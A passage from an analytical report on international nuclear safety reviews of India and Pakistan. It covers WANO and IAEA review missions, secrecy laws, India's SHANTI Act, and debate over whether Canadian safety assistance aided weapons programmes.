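Some of these visits may have been follow-ups, but the Government of India's *National Report Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2022) confirms that WANO had completed a first round of reviews at every operating plant. The pattern also predates the separation plan. WANO's team was due at Narora in January 2000, and the station did not come under safeguards until December 2014.

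India is also open about Kaiga and Madras in other ways. Its 2022 report to other states listed flooding on the road to Kaiga among the significant events. NPCIL lets Indian citizens request a visit to any of its nuclear plants and arranges tours for students, so students can see inside Kaiga even though IAEA safeguards inspectors cannot.

India objected to giving an international agency a permanent right to count the plutonium leaving these reactors and report any discrepancy, but it evidently did not object to foreigners entering them.

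WANO's access proves little, because the reactors' daily work is producing electricity and most of the sensitive steps happen elsewhere. However, heavy-water reactors are also refuelled as part of their daily operation, and the pace of refuelling can indicate something about the plutonium they produce.

### What refuelling records could reveal

In a reactor, some of the uranium in the fuel turns into plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon designers want. If the fuel stays in longer, some of the plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240, which sometimes splits by itself and can set off a weapon too early, weakening the explosion. Rajaraman, an Indian physicist who also worked on the 2006 study, explains that a producer of weapon-grade plutonium therefore has to remove the fuel early, leaving much of its energy unused.

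Burn-up is the heat a tonne of fuel has produced by the time it leaves the reactor. Nayyar and colleagues use 6,700 megawatt-days per tonne (MWd/t) for a normal Indian heavy-water reactor and 1,000 MWd/t for one making weapon-grade plutonium. The IAEA's *Status report 74* (2011) gives a heat output of 754.5 MW for India's design with 220 MW of electrical output, or about 275,400 megawatt-days over a year at full power.

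The fuel needed each year is the heat divided by the burn-up:

- **Normal operation:** 275,400 ÷ 6,700 = about 41 tonnes.
- **Low burn-up:** 275,400 ÷ 1,000 = about 275 tonnes.

At low burn-up, the reactor needs 6.7 times as much fuel to produce the same electricity. Nayyar and colleagues give a lower figure for normal fuel use, 33 tonnes a year, apparently because they assumed a lower heat output, but their ratio is the same. The first fuel load weighs about 56 tonnes. Staff would take about 16 months to replace that amount in normal operation, but at low burn-up they would repeatedly have to do so in under 11 weeks.

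A safety reviewer would easily notice refuelling this frequent. The fuelling machines would run several times as often as at a similar plant, with more wear and maintenance, and the storage pool would fill quickly. A reviewer from another operator of such reactors would know roughly what was normal and would probably ask why this plant was different. The electricity figures would not reveal the difference, since the output could be the same.

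India would not have to run the whole reactor this way. If a fraction *f* of the heat came from low-burn-up fuel, total fuel use would rise by a factor of 1 + 5.7*f*. Nayyar and colleagues assume that each tonne of low-burn-up fuel yields about 1 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, and that a simple weapon needs 3 to 6 kg. The results for one reactor in a year are:

| Share of heat from low-burn-up fuel | Increase in fuel use | Weapon-grade plutonium |
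|---|---|---|
| 100% | 570% | About 275 kg |
| 10% | 57% | About 28 kg |
| 1% | 6% | Under 3 kg |

An increase of 6% could be mistaken for ordinary variation, such as a year at lower power or the early removal of leaking fuel, but it would yield less than one weapon's worth of plutonium from each reactor. Producing enough for several weapons a year from a single reactor would leave clear evidence in the records, though spreading production over all eight reactors would make it harder to detect.

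The reviewer still could not conclude that India was making bombs. A new reactor discharges some of its fuel early for ordinary reasons, and a plant might do the same if its fuel had a manufacturing fault. The records also would not show where the fuel went after it left the station. A careful reviewer could say only that the plant was using far more fuel than its electricity output required, and that production of weapon-grade plutonium was one possible explanation.

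Nayyar and colleagues found no evidence that India had made weapon-grade plutonium in its unsafeguarded power reactors. They calculated that it could have produced up to 1,450 kg this way between 1984 and 1995, in addition to the 425 kg in the outside estimate. India had enough capacity to make the fuel, but reprocessing would have been a tighter limit. They did not know whether the fuelling machines could work 6.7 times as fast as usual, which an engineer who had spent two weeks at one of the stations might have been able to tell them.

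### From the invitation to the report

Which barriers mattered in each country depended partly on what a visitor could learn there. Pakistan could protect its weapons programme almost entirely by choosing which plants visitors saw. The government could tolerate fairly free questioning inside its power stations as long as it kept visitors away from Kahuta and Khushab.

India could also choose which plant an IAEA safety team reviewed, and it chose Rajasthan 3 and 4, two reactors already under safeguards. They had joined the IAEA's list of safeguarded facilities only in March 2010, and until October 2009 that list included none of the reactors India had built to its own design. These dates support the idea that safeguards were part of the reason India waited so long to invite an IAEA safety team.

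WANO expects to review all its members' power stations, so India could not keep reviewers away from the eight reactors by offering a different one for review. It had to rely on the scope of the review, which gives reviewers no reason to ask what happened to the fuel, and on the confidentiality of the report.

These two barriers offer less protection than keeping reviewers out altogether. Some of WANO's reviewers work for companies owned by governments that would like to know more about India's plutonium, and an engineer who saw an overfull storage pool would remember it despite any confidentiality agreement. NPCIL presumably judged that reviewers would see nothing worth reporting, or that a few private impressions would do little harm. Either judgment would be easier to make if the reactors were running normally.

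### Secrecy law

The Official Secrets Act of 1923, which both countries inherited from British India, gives staff at the plants a stronger reason to be careful than a confidentiality agreement does. It makes it a crime to pass secret information to a foreign power, or to enter or sketch a prohibited place for a purpose harmful to the state.

India also had a law specific to nuclear work, the Atomic Energy Act of 1962, which let the government restrict information about any existing or planned atomic plant, including how it worked. It covered power stations as well as military sites. Officials could therefore let a foreign team discuss a plant's maintenance but forbid disclosure of other information about the plant, without having to prove that the reactor had a military purpose.

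The Right to Information Act of 2005, by contrast, requires NPCIL and AERB to answer citizens' requests for information, except where disclosure would harm India's security or strategic interests. Citizens can ask how a reactor performed last year, but a request for the refuelling log of one of the eight reactors outside international safeguards would probably be refused under this exemption.

The 1962 law was in force for all the Indian reviews up to 2022. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India* explains that Parliament replaced it with the SHANTI Act in December 2025. Private Indian companies may now apply to build, own and operate nuclear power plants, according to MP-IDSA's *SHANTI Act and India’s Nuclear Energy Governance Framework*. This could make secrecy harder to manage, since more of the people who know how plants run will work outside the government. Secrecy could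 also become less necessary at those plants if they are civilian from the start.

Pakistan's National Command Authority Act of 2010 puts the body that controls the nuclear arsenal in charge of the country's nuclear assets and the protection of its programme. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC) can host a safety team at a power station, but the command authority would decide whether to open a weapons site.

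### Regulators outside the fence

India's own safety regulators once had more access to its military sites. The Department of Atomic Energy formed a safety review committee in 1972 to oversee research reactors, and in 1975 widened the committee's scope to all the department's facilities. The committee held its first meeting after that change at BARC, in the office of its chairman, A. K. Ganguly, who was also BARC's director of health and safety.

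That arrangement was not independent, but it had the same people review both power reactors and military facilities. AERB, a civilian safety regulator founded in 1983, took over the committee's work and in June 1988 replaced the committee with a new one, SARCOP. For some years, SARCOP discussed problems at Dhruva, the reactor that made much of India's weapons plutonium, as well as at the test breeder, fuel-cycle and waste plants, and power stations.

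This ended in 2000, about two years after India's weapons tests, when the department removed BARC's facilities from AERB's jurisdiction. BARC now regulates their safety through internal committees. AERB's staff had long handled sensitive information, and a safety committee can examine a cooling pump without learning how a bomb works, so a government wish to keep military work from outsiders, even Indian ones, may not fully explain the change. This weakened safety oversight, because the people who check Dhruva now answer to the organisation that runs it.

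AERB kept responsibility for the power reactors, whether or not they were under IAEA safeguards. Its list of 22 operating reactors, *Nuclear Power Plants*, includes both the unsafeguarded Madras station and the safeguarded Tarapur 1 and 2. AERB's authority therefore has different limits from the IAEA's. AERB can send an inspector to the Kaiga power station but not to the Dhruva research reactor, and the IAEA's safeguards inspectors can go to neither.

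The boundary in Pakistan is less clear on paper. In *Assessment of Nuclear Safety and Security Regime of Pakistan*, Majeed writes that PNRA has full authority over radiation protection, nuclear safety and nuclear security. His list of what it regulates covers power plants, research reactors, hospitals and industrial users of radiation, along with transport and waste. It omits Kahuta and Khushab, and he assigns management of the country's nuclear assets to the National Command Authority. Yet he also writes that PNRA oversees the physical safety of those assets, which might seem to include weapons sites.

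The list is a better guide than the general phrase. Majeed formerly taught at a PAEC-supervised institute and is keen to present Pakistan's system as comprehensive, so he had good reason to mention any inspection of a military reactor. PNRA's published work concerns the civilian programme, and its ordinary inspectors are unlikely to have free access to Khushab.

### Security missions

Neither country appears to have hosted one of the IAEA's IPPAS security missions, though the evidence for this is stronger for Pakistan. Majeed gives the dates of the IAEA's visits to review PNRA, but on IPPAS he mentions only that PNRA has supplied experts for missions to other countries and that Pakistan is a contact point for the IAEA's database of good practices. An article so favourable to Pakistan's record would hardly have left out a mission to Pakistan. India's national reports do not mention an IPPAS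 mission either, but this is weaker evidence because the reports are about safety.

Both governments have good reasons to be wary of IPPAS missions. Finding a leaking pump in a safety review does not make a plant easier to attack, but an IPPAS team needs to know how long the guards take to arrive and whether an insider could get past them. A written record of those weak points would be valuable to a thief. The methods used to guard civilian plants, and sometimes the forces, may also protect military sites. IPPAS missions are confidential and can be limited to civilian plants, so they need not expose the arsenal, but confidentiality matters more than in a safety review.

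Pakistan has been more open about its training and rules. In March 2016 its centre for nuclear security training hosted the annual meeting of an international network of such centres, the first held outside the IAEA's headquarters. In 2019 Pakistan issued new regulations on physical protection, covering insiders and cyberattacks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, named Pakistan the most improved country with nuclear materials in its 2020 security index, partly because of rules like these. Countries score points on the index for adopting regulations, which foreigners can read without visiting a site, but the index cannot measure how well the guards at Chashma or Karachi would follow them.

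## Did outside review reach the national regulators?

The IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) sent its first mission to Pakistan in 2014 and to India in 2015, and made follow-up visits to both in 2022. Much of its advice goes to ministers and parliaments. They are slower to act than a power station manager, who can order work such as a fire door inspection when a safety team advises it.

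### Judging the law as well as the plant

Most members of an IRRS team work for nuclear regulators in other countries. They compare the host's arrangements with the IAEA's safety standards, starting with the law and the government's duties, then examining how the regulator licenses plants, inspects them, enforces its rules and prepares for emergencies. The regulator assesses itself beforehand and sends the team the results. During the visit, the reviewers interview the regulator's staff, meet other government bodies and join inspections. Their findings take the same forms as an OSART's.

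Reviewing a national regulator is more delicate than reviewing a plant. A plant review may embarrass managers over a badly written maintenance procedure, but a finding that the law doesn't protect the regulator from the organisations it regulates is a criticism of how the government has arranged its own powers. In a state with a weapons programme, asking whom the regulator answers to can also lead quickly to the officials who run military nuclear work.

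The regulator may welcome the criticism, though. If foreign experts recommend that the government protect the regulator's independence, the regulator's chairman can cite that recommendation to the finance ministry and the cabinet.

### Pakistan's first mission

Pakistan asked for an IRRS mission in November 2006, but circumstances outside the regulator's control delayed it. Pakistan asked again in August 2011, five months after the Fukushima accident. Seventeen experts from 15 countries met in Islamabad from 28 April to 9 May 2014, according to the IAEA's full report, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Pakistan* (2014). Their leader, Liu Hua, came from China, which had supplied the reactors at Chashma. Two of the reviewers came from the United States and one from Canada.

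The review covered nearly everything the Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority (PNRA) regulates: power plants, research reactors, waste facilities, decommissioning, and radiation sources in places such as hospitals. It left out patients' exposure to radiation and the transport of radioactive material. The reviewers watched PNRA's staff inspect a research reactor and a hospital, and observed its emergency centre during an exercise at Chashma.

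The reviewers called PNRA "an independent and competent regulatory body" and noted that its technical staff had grown from 38 in 2003 to 283. They also made 13 recommendations and 31 suggestions, some of which concerned basic points of law. Pakistan's legal framework did not fully establish that a plant's operator remains responsible for safety even when it complies with every regulation. It also did not settle who had to set aside money for waste and decommissioning. PNRA had drafted but not approved a regulation on resolving disputes with the organisations it licensed.

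The reviewers also noted that PNRA reports to the federal government and takes instructions from it, but they received no formal evidence of which position its chairman reported to. They wrote that the government needed to name the position officially for the regulator to function correctly, but they did not make this a formal finding or recommendation.

### Closing the findings

A smaller team, led by Rob Campbell from the United Kingdom, returned from 28 February to 7 March 2022. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Pakistan* (2022) lists all 13 recommendations and 29 of the 31 suggestions as closed. By then PNRA had overseen the construction and start-up of three new reactors and modernised its emergency centre, as the first team had advised.

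Often the evidence for closing a finding was a new document:

| Gap found in 2014 | What had changed by 2022 |
|---|---|
| Basic safety principles missing from the legal framework | PNRA had issued a National Safety Policy and revised its regulations |
| No clear legal duty to fund waste management and decommissioning | New regulations required operators to provide the money, with the government responsible if a decommissioning fund fell short |
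| No approved way to resolve disputes between PNRA and its licensees | Regulations issued in 2019 allowed PNRA's chairman to set up special tribunals |
| Weak formal links between PNRA and other authorities | PNRA had written a procedure and signed agreements with several of them |

These are the right remedies for gaps in the rules, and the regulator took the review seriously enough to work through 42 findings. But some of the new rules were still untested in 2022. No dispute had required a tribunal by then, and the regulations give the chairman the final say on a tribunal's decision unless the losing side goes to court.

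The follow-up review did not address the unclear reporting line. The team checked progress on the earlier recommendations and suggestions, and it recorded that the earlier review had made none about the regulator's establishment and independence. A government can therefore close every recommendation while a problem that the reviewers plainly described remains unresolved. This is one good reason for the IAEA's warning, printed at the front of both reports, that the number of findings is not a measure of a regulator and that nobody should compare the totals between countries.

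Officials from the Strategic Plans Division, the secretariat of Pakistan's nuclear command authority, attended the opening meeting in 2022. The review covered only civilian facilities, and nothing in it suggests that the visiting foreign regulators discussed weapons. But the people responsible for the arsenal were apparently interested in the regulators' questions.

### India's narrower review

The IAEA's mission to India lasted 12 days and ended in late March 2015. According to the agency's announcement of preliminary findings on the last day, the mission covered only the regulation of nuclear power plants. Research reactors were outside its scope, so the team did not need to ask why the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre regulates the safety of its own sites. However, the announcement counts all 21 of India's operating power reactors, without excluding those outside safeguards. The IAEA's safety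 staff could therefore examine how India regulated reactors that the agency's inspectors had no right to enter.

Ramzi Jammal of Canada's nuclear regulator led the IAEA team that reviewed India's regulator. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA team completes review of Indian regulator* (2015), the other members came from countries including the United States, Britain and Israel, which, like India, has not joined the NPT.

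The central finding concerned the independence of the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB). The government had created AERB in 1983 by an executive order under the Atomic Energy Act of 1962, so it could reorganise the board without asking parliament. AERB reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also headed the Department of Atomic Energy. That department controls NPCIL, so the regulator's superior was in effect the owner of the plants. After Fukushima the government had introduced a bill to create a statutory regulator, but the bill lapsed when parliament's term ended in 2014.

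The reviewers recommended that the government "embed the AERB's regulatory independence in law" and separate the board from bodies whose interests could unduly influence it. They asked AERB to check that its own arrangements kept it independent in practice. They also asked the government for a national safety policy and suggested that AERB consider more frequent routine inspections at the plants.

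The team also praised AERB's research, training and use of lessons from operating plants, and Jammal called the board experienced and knowledgeable. S. S. Bajaj, AERB's chairman, emphasised this praise, welcoming "the acknowledgement of the effectiveness of India's safety regulation". He also committed AERB to the suggested improvements, and the board began work on an action plan. It could change how often its inspectors visited Kaiga, but any law about the board would have to come from Parliament.

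A follow-up team came in June 2022, more than seven years later. India still had no statute establishing AERB, so the government had not fully carried out the main recommendation.

| | Pakistan | India |
|---|---|---|
| First mission | April–May 2014 | March 2015 |
| Facilities covered | Power plants, research reactors, waste facilities, radiation sources, decommissioning | Power plants only |
| Regulator's independence | Judged independent, with an unclear reporting line | Government advised to secure it in law |
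| Follow-up | February–March 2022 | June 2022 |
| Publication | Both full reports are public | The IAEA announced the 2015 findings; it is unclear whether India released the full report |

### What the SHANTI Act changed

When India finally legislated in December 2025, it took less than a week. According to MP-IDSA, a minister introduced the SHANTI Bill on 15 December, the two houses passed it on 17 and 18 December, and the president signed it on 20 December. IMPRI's *Reforming the SHANTI Act*, a commentary from an Indian policy institute, objects that the government used its majority to pass the bill as introduced instead of referring it to a parliamentary committee. A committee could have asked the head of AERB, in public or in private, what the regulator would need to be independent.

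The president has signed the Act, but it comes into force only when the government publishes a starting date in the official gazette, as Nuclear Engineering International's *India passes SHANTI nuclear bill* explains. The government had not done so by 17 April 2026, when officials at a workshop in New Delhi explained what companies could do in the meantime, according to the Central Electricity Authority's *Workshop on the SHANTI Act, 2025* (2026). In August the Department of Atomic Energy published draft rules and invited comments until 4 September, as World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026) reported.

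The Act gives AERB a statutory basis and stronger legal powers. Once it is in force, the government would need parliament's approval to abolish the board. People can challenge a regulatory decision before a new redressal council, then an appeals tribunal and finally the Supreme Court.

Someone at the April workshop asked whether India could license a foreign reactor design based on a foreign regulator's approval. The answer was that the application must include the foreign approval, but India must still do its own review, and the Indian regulator's assessment is final. The session's chairman warned against relying on another country's regulator, citing the Boeing 737 Max, which American regulators had certified before its fatal crashes.

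AERB needs more than legal status to be independent. *Atomic juncture*, in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reports that the central government will control the board's appointments, staffing and institutional support. Such control does not necessarily prevent independence, since Pakistan's federal government appoints all ten members of PNRA and the IAEA's reviewers still considered it independent. Which part of the government has the influence matters more. India's Department of Atomic Energy oversees the company that runs the reactors and also drafted the rules under the new Act. In Deccan Herald's *Can AERB power India's nuclear ambition*, a former AERB director writes that the board has depended extensively on the department for its staff and argues that it must now show that it can function independently.

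M. V. Ramana, a physicist and longtime critic of India's nuclear programme, told Down To Earth that AERB has a conflict of interest because it promotes nuclear expansion, licenses projects and underwrites liability. The last claim does not match the scheme that officials described at the workshop, in which the operator pays first after an accident, up to a limit that depends on the reactor's size, and the central government covers further damage up to a national ceiling. But there is still reason to worry about a conflict of interest, because the government wants to expand nuclear capacity more than tenfold by 2047, would bear part of the cost of an accident, and controls the regulator's staffing.

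The Act also allows only the central government to enrich uranium above a threshold, reprocess spent fuel, manage high-level waste and produce heavy water. Private companies can build and run power stations, make fuel, and enrich uranium up to that threshold. The reserved work includes the main steps by which a civil nuclear industry could supply a weapons programme, though these steps also have civilian uses.

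Besides reserving some activities to the government, the Act allows exemptions from regulatory oversight on grounds of national defence and security, according to Down To Earth. In 2000, the government used an administrative order to remove the Bhabha centre from inspection by AERB. The new Act gives it parliament's authority to keep sensitive work closed to the regulator. A different clause lets the government, with AERB's approval, exempt a facility from licensing or liability if the risk is "insignificant", which the Act does not define.

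It is hard to tell how much of this came from the IRRS mission. The Act does part of what the reviewers recommended, and the government's summary, PIB's *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI)* (2025), lists statutory recognition of AERB among the key points. But the government had tried to create a statutory regulator before the reviewers arrived, and then left their recommendation unmet for a decade. It acted when it wanted private companies to invest in reactors. The review probably helped keep the issue under discussion and gave officials an agreed description of the problem, while the need for investment made it urgent.

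### Reporting to other governments

An IRRS mission requires an invitation, but the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which both countries have joined, places a standing duty on each party to report how it meets the treaty's obligations. These cover matters such as legislation, staffing, emergency plans, and the siting, design and operation of plants. They also require each party to separate its regulator effectively from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy, and the IRRS team had criticised India on this point.

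The reports must also cover how a state has responded to problems identified at earlier meetings and by international review missions. A recommendation that a government accepted in private therefore comes up again in front of other governments.

In the latest round, parties had to submit their reports by 1 September 2025, send questions on one another's reports by 15 December and answer them by 16 March 2026. They met in Vienna from 13 to 24 April and divided into seven groups, each mixing countries with large, small and no nuclear power programmes. Of the 98 parties, 79 presented their reports to their groups, and most of those took further questions. Each group then agreed by consensus on its review of each country.

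Faizan Mansoor of Pakistan, who had been PNRA's chairman during the 2022 follow-up mission, presided over the meeting. The parties had elected him in advance. His job was to run the sessions and steer the parties towards an agreed summary, and he had no power to grade India's report or anyone else's. In his opening speech he asked delegates to keep the discussion technical and non-political.

India attended the Convention on Nuclear Safety's review meeting. The Convention's *Summary Report* (2026) lists the countries that submitted no national report, submitted one late, asked no written questions or answered none. Neither India nor Pakistan is on any of these lists, so both took part in every stage. China submitted its national report late.

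The parties exchanged 5,481 written questions and left only 79 unanswered. The formal conclusions were milder, with 57 suggestions, 164 "challenges" and 207 areas of good performance. A group that needs everyone's agreement is unlikely to write harsh criticism. The written questions are probably more searching, because a government can ask one without persuading the others. The treaty has no penalties, and 13 parties submitted no report.

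The IAEA posts each country's national report on its website 90 days after the meeting unless that country objects. Neither India nor Pakistan was among the 12 parties whose reports were already online when the meeting took place.

### "No clear roadmap"

In 2014, reviewers on an IRRS mission suggested that Pakistan consider joining the Joint Convention, a treaty under which states report on the safety of their spent fuel and radioactive waste. In 2018 Pakistan formed a group to study the idea, with members from the regulator, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission and the Strategic Plans Division. The group put its questions to the IAEA at an online workshop in 2021.

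When the reviewers returned in 2022, they raised the subject with a director general at the foreign ministry. The ministry's representatives replied that the process was slow because Pakistan took joining a treaty seriously. They said lawyers had to vet the text, and the government had to clarify responsibilities and perhaps change its laws. The reviewers acknowledged some progress but saw "no clear roadmap and commitment" and left the suggestion open.

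The ministry's answer described a procedure and raised no objection to the treaty. Officials may be hesitating because they don't want to explain their plans for spent fuel to other governments every few years, since Pakistan's waste policy treats it as a valuable asset and postpones deciding what to do with it. The Strategic Plans Division's place in the study group suggests that the military side had a say. The reviewers got a senior diplomat to account for eight years without a decision, and they put his ministry's answer on the public record, but they could not make Pakistan decide.

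## Did safety assistance also help the weapons programmes?

After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, opposition politicians in Canada accused their government of having helped. They criticised the CANDU Owners Group (COG), which had managed the repair project at Karachi and had exchanged information with Indian engineers since 1989. *No wrongdoing in sale of reactors, says minister* (O'Neill, 1998) reported that Bill Blaikie, a New Democrat member of parliament, accused the group's experts of "aiding and abetting the nuclear arms race" and demanded their recall.

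Martin, who directed research for a campaign group called the Nuclear Awareness Project, supplied much of the argument. He wrote that neither country clearly separated its military programme from its civilian one, so "aid for one is aid for the other". He thought refusing help would have been a powerful sanction because it would have forced the Canadian-supplied reactors at Karachi and Rajasthan to close.

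Help with a power reactor could benefit a weapons programme in several ways, each of which needs different evidence to establish. Canadian experts could pass on sensitive knowledge directly. Engineers could use what they learned at a reactor under safeguards at one that was not. Foreign help could also free up money and skilled staff, which the government could then use for weapons.

### The government's reply

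Deputy Prime Minister Herb Gray told the House of Commons there was "no evidence whatsoever" that Canadian technicians were helping either military programme. According to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #117 of the 36th Parliament, 1st Session*, he said Canada was providing safety information for civilian reactors it had supplied before 1976, in line with the IAEA's views, and asked his opponent why he was against civilian safety. COG likewise described its purpose as mutual assistance in running CANDU reactors safely.

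People living near a reactor in Karachi had no say in whether Pakistan joined the NPT, and a burst pressure tube would endanger them either way. That is a good reason to provide safety assistance, but it does not show that the assistance had no military use.

The government also understated what Canada had done. In another reply recorded by openparliament.ca, it told the Commons that Canada had shared only publicly known, non-proprietary information. Ralph Lysyshyn, a senior foreign ministry official, had given a fuller account on 2 June, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs and International Trade's *Evidence* (1998). Besides the information exchange, Canada had in 1990 offered both countries limited technical assistance for the reactors it had supplied, which Pakistan accepted and India refused. The AECL team that supervised the removal of a fuel channel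 at Karachi did more than share public information.

Martin asked why India and Pakistan paid to join COG if the information was public. They were also paying for the seminars and visits the group arranged. He had a better point about the government's refusal to give his organisation a list of the information it had provided, because a list would have settled much of the argument.

### Tritium

Martin's main example of sensitive knowledge was the handling of tritium, the radioactive by-product that had worried safeguards officials at Karachi. He wrote that Canada had "likely" shared its expertise with both countries in the name of worker safety, but cited no document showing that it had.

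Pakistani officials reportedly asked at least once for safety assistance that would also have been militarily useful. Kenneth Wagstaff of Canada's nuclear regulator told the committee that they had informally requested help in separating tritium, for health and safety reasons. The request may have been sincere, since Canada removes tritium from its own reactors for those reasons. Wagstaff did not say how Canada had answered. He said nobody could establish that India or Pakistan had separated tritium from the Canadian-supplied reactors, and that there were other ways to produce it.

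Martin's extracts from COG's annual reports show no sign of such help. In 1994 the group arranged 12 visits to Canadian facilities for engineers from Argentina, Pakistan and India. The subjects listed include pump testing, feedwater flow and fuel channel inspection, but not tritium. The list gives only examples, but Martin chose the extracts to support his case and is unlikely to have left out a mention of tritium. The closest item is a 1991 radiation protection audit at Karachi. The auditors probably considered workers' exposure to tritium, but measuring and limiting exposure is different from collecting tritium for use.

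In India's case, suspicion fell on a 1996 tour of two Ontario power stations by Y. S. R. Prasad, the head of NPCIL, which Stackhouse (1998) reported in *How the nuclear ban bent for India*. One of the stations, Darlington, had a tritium extraction plant, and India was preparing to use an extraction technique of its own. Prasad said that he had not seen the plant and that India had developed its technique without Canadian help. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the accounts of his trip differ. He called it "a social visit", while Ontario Hydro said he had come to brief its staff on accidents at Indian reactors. Still, a chief executive is unlikely to learn an industrial process from a tour, and nothing published contradicts his denial.

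Private conversations are harder to rule out, because export officials could not check what scientists told each other. Many senior Indian scientists had trained in Canada and kept friends there. P. K. Iyengar, a former chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, told Stackhouse that he and his colleagues had "exchanged notes" with Canadians on visits in the 1980s and early 1990s, mostly about pure science.

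### Canadians at Narora and Kakrapar

Martin also charged that technicians from AECL and Ontario Hydro had worked at Narora and Kakrapar, neither of which was then under safeguards. He cited COG's report for 1995–96, which supports part of the claim. It lists three visits to NPCIL that COG arranged that year, covering Bombay and the Rajasthan, Narora and Kakrapar stations. The visitors were experts from Ontario Hydro and Hydro-Québec and a consultant. The report does not mention AECL staff, and it describes technical visits rather than repair work.

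The subjects mattered to the plants. COG's list, which also covers visits to Canada that year, includes managing the life of pressure tubes and a technique for finding and moving the spacers around them. The spacers keep each hot tube from touching the cooler tube that surrounds it. If the two touch, hydrogen can collect at the cold spot and crack the metal. Moving a spacer can therefore prevent an accident and also let the reactor run longer.

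India had refused the 1990 offer, but an AECL spokesman told O'Neill that company staff had carried out safety tests in both India and Pakistan, within a "very narrow scope of work" that had ended some months earlier. O'Neill does not name the Indian plants.

Stackhouse reports that a different group of Canadians spent two weeks at Kakrapar in January 1998, on a peer-review team that also included American technicians. This was probably a WANO team, since the Indian government says it first invited WANO in 1998. If so, Kakrapar had a WANO review two years before Narora did, and NPCIL opened Kakrapar to foreigners four months before India's weapons tests.

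Martin's strongest argument was that knowledge gained at Rajasthan would carry over to the Indian reactors copied from it. His earlier study, *Past CANDU Sales* (CCNR, 1996), notes that every Indian heavy-water reactor before Kakrapar 2 had pressure tubes made of the same alloy, so anything engineers learned about ageing tubes at Rajasthan was useful at Madras and Narora. Some of the knowledge went there directly. In 1991 an engineer from the unsafeguarded Madras station attended a meeting in Argentina on heavy-water reactor safety, which COG helped to organise, and 40 people came to the group's seminar in Bombay in 1994.

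Canada's export policy rested on the same reasoning. Lysyshyn told the committee that Canada's agreements with its nuclear customers also covered equipment those customers built by using or copying Canadian technology. India had no such agreement with Canada, but its power reactors were the kind of equipment the rule was meant to cover.

It is well documented that Canadian safety knowledge reached reactors that India could have used to make weapons material, but the claim that it contributed to any weapon is an inference. The physicists who studied the stations' fuel use in 1997 found no evidence that it did. Wagstaff added that neither country had much reason to cheat at a reactor under safeguards when it had plenty of uninspected material elsewhere. This is reassuring about Karachi and Rajasthan, but it doesn't apply to Narora, which was not under safeguards.

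### Freed resources or forced closure?

Foreign safety assistance frees resources for weapons only if the government would otherwise have done the repairs itself and moves the staff or money it saves into weapons work. In India, the two kinds of work overlapped at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which worked on both pressure tubes and weapons plutonium. But Martin gives no figures for any shift of staff or money into weapons work, and neither India nor Pakistan publishes a weapons budget that could be used to check for one.

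In Pakistan, foreign help seems at first to have brought the power station more government money. CCNR reports that PAEC asked its government for $40 million in 1992 to upgrade the Karachi reactor. By the next year, the government had approved $32 million, based on the promise of Canadian aid.

Martin's claims about resources and closure also conflict. If the Karachi reactor would have shut without Canadian help, that help did not spare Pakistan any repairs. It kept Pakistani engineers busy at the plant when they might otherwise have been free for other work, including weapons. If Pakistan would have repaired the reactor alone, the help may have freed some engineers, but refusing it would not have closed the plant.

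Rajasthan 2 is a fair test of whether refusing safety assistance would have forced a reactor to close. In June 1994 Donald Lawson, a former president of AECL's CANDU division, warned the IAEA that a pressure tube at the Rajasthan station could rupture "at any time". India shut down Rajasthan 2 that August, and engineers found hydrogen blisters in several tubes. In March 1995 COG's managing director led a team to Bombay and reached an informal agreement to help with inspection and quality control while India replaced the tubes. He asked the Canadian government how far he could go. Indian officials told Stackhouse that AECL and Ontario Hydro refused their request for help with the repairs.

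India replaced the tubes in all 306 channels on its own, and the reactor still runs. The refusal to help may have delayed India, but it did not work as a sanction. Doing the work alone also gave NPCIL's engineers practice at a job they later repeated at the unsafeguarded Madras station.

The critics had good reason to distrust the industry's motives, and a company that hopes to sell repairs should not decide which repairs count as safety work. In its report for 1990, COG called its work at Karachi "a positive step toward re-establishing technical co-operation with Pakistan". In 1993 NPCIL invited Western companies to qualify for replacing pressure tubes, and CCNR argues that AECL wanted the contracts. Bratt, in his history of Canadian reactor exports, concludes that economic interests usually outweighed Canada's stated principles.

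In the most serious allegation made in 1998, Bob Mills, an opposition member, told the committee that a CIA report had described American and Canadian technology as a base for Pakistan's rocket and nuclear programmes. He mentioned the report while discussing China's promise not to pass on Canadian technology, and did not link it to COG's safety work. Neither he nor Martin produced evidence tracing any weapon, or the material in one, to safety assistance.

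### The suppliers' exception

Canada had set its own rule separating safety assistance from nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear explosion, set one for all its members, who agree on common guidelines for nuclear exports. In 1992 they agreed not to supply nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless it accepted comprehensive safeguards, which the group calls "full-scope". India and Pakistan do not meet this condition because their safeguards agreements are item-specific.

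The guidelines, which the IAEA publishes, contain an exception for safety. A supplier may authorise an export without full-scope safeguards if:

- the case is exceptional;
- the export is essential for the safe operation of an existing facility; and
- safeguards apply to that facility.

The supplier should inform the other members and, where appropriate, consult them. No part of the policy applies to contracts made on or before 3 April 1992.

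These terms deal with part of Martin's objection. They do not allow new reactors, and they would have ruled out reactor parts for Narora or Kakrapar in the 1990s because neither station was under safeguards. They do not cover the knowledge that engineers carry from one plant to another, or the resources that assistance frees for other uses. They are political commitments that each government applies for itself, so a supplier can decide that its own sale is "essential". According to Carnegie Endowment (2017), first Russia and then China tested the group's credibility with their nuclear exports to India and Pakistan.

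### Fuel for Tarapur

Tarapur 1 and 2, the American boiling water reactors near Mumbai, were the hardest test of the exception. They were under safeguards but ran on enriched uranium, which India had to import. The United States had stopped supplying it in 1980, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*. Russia shipped fuel in February 2001. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains that Russia cited safety as the reason.

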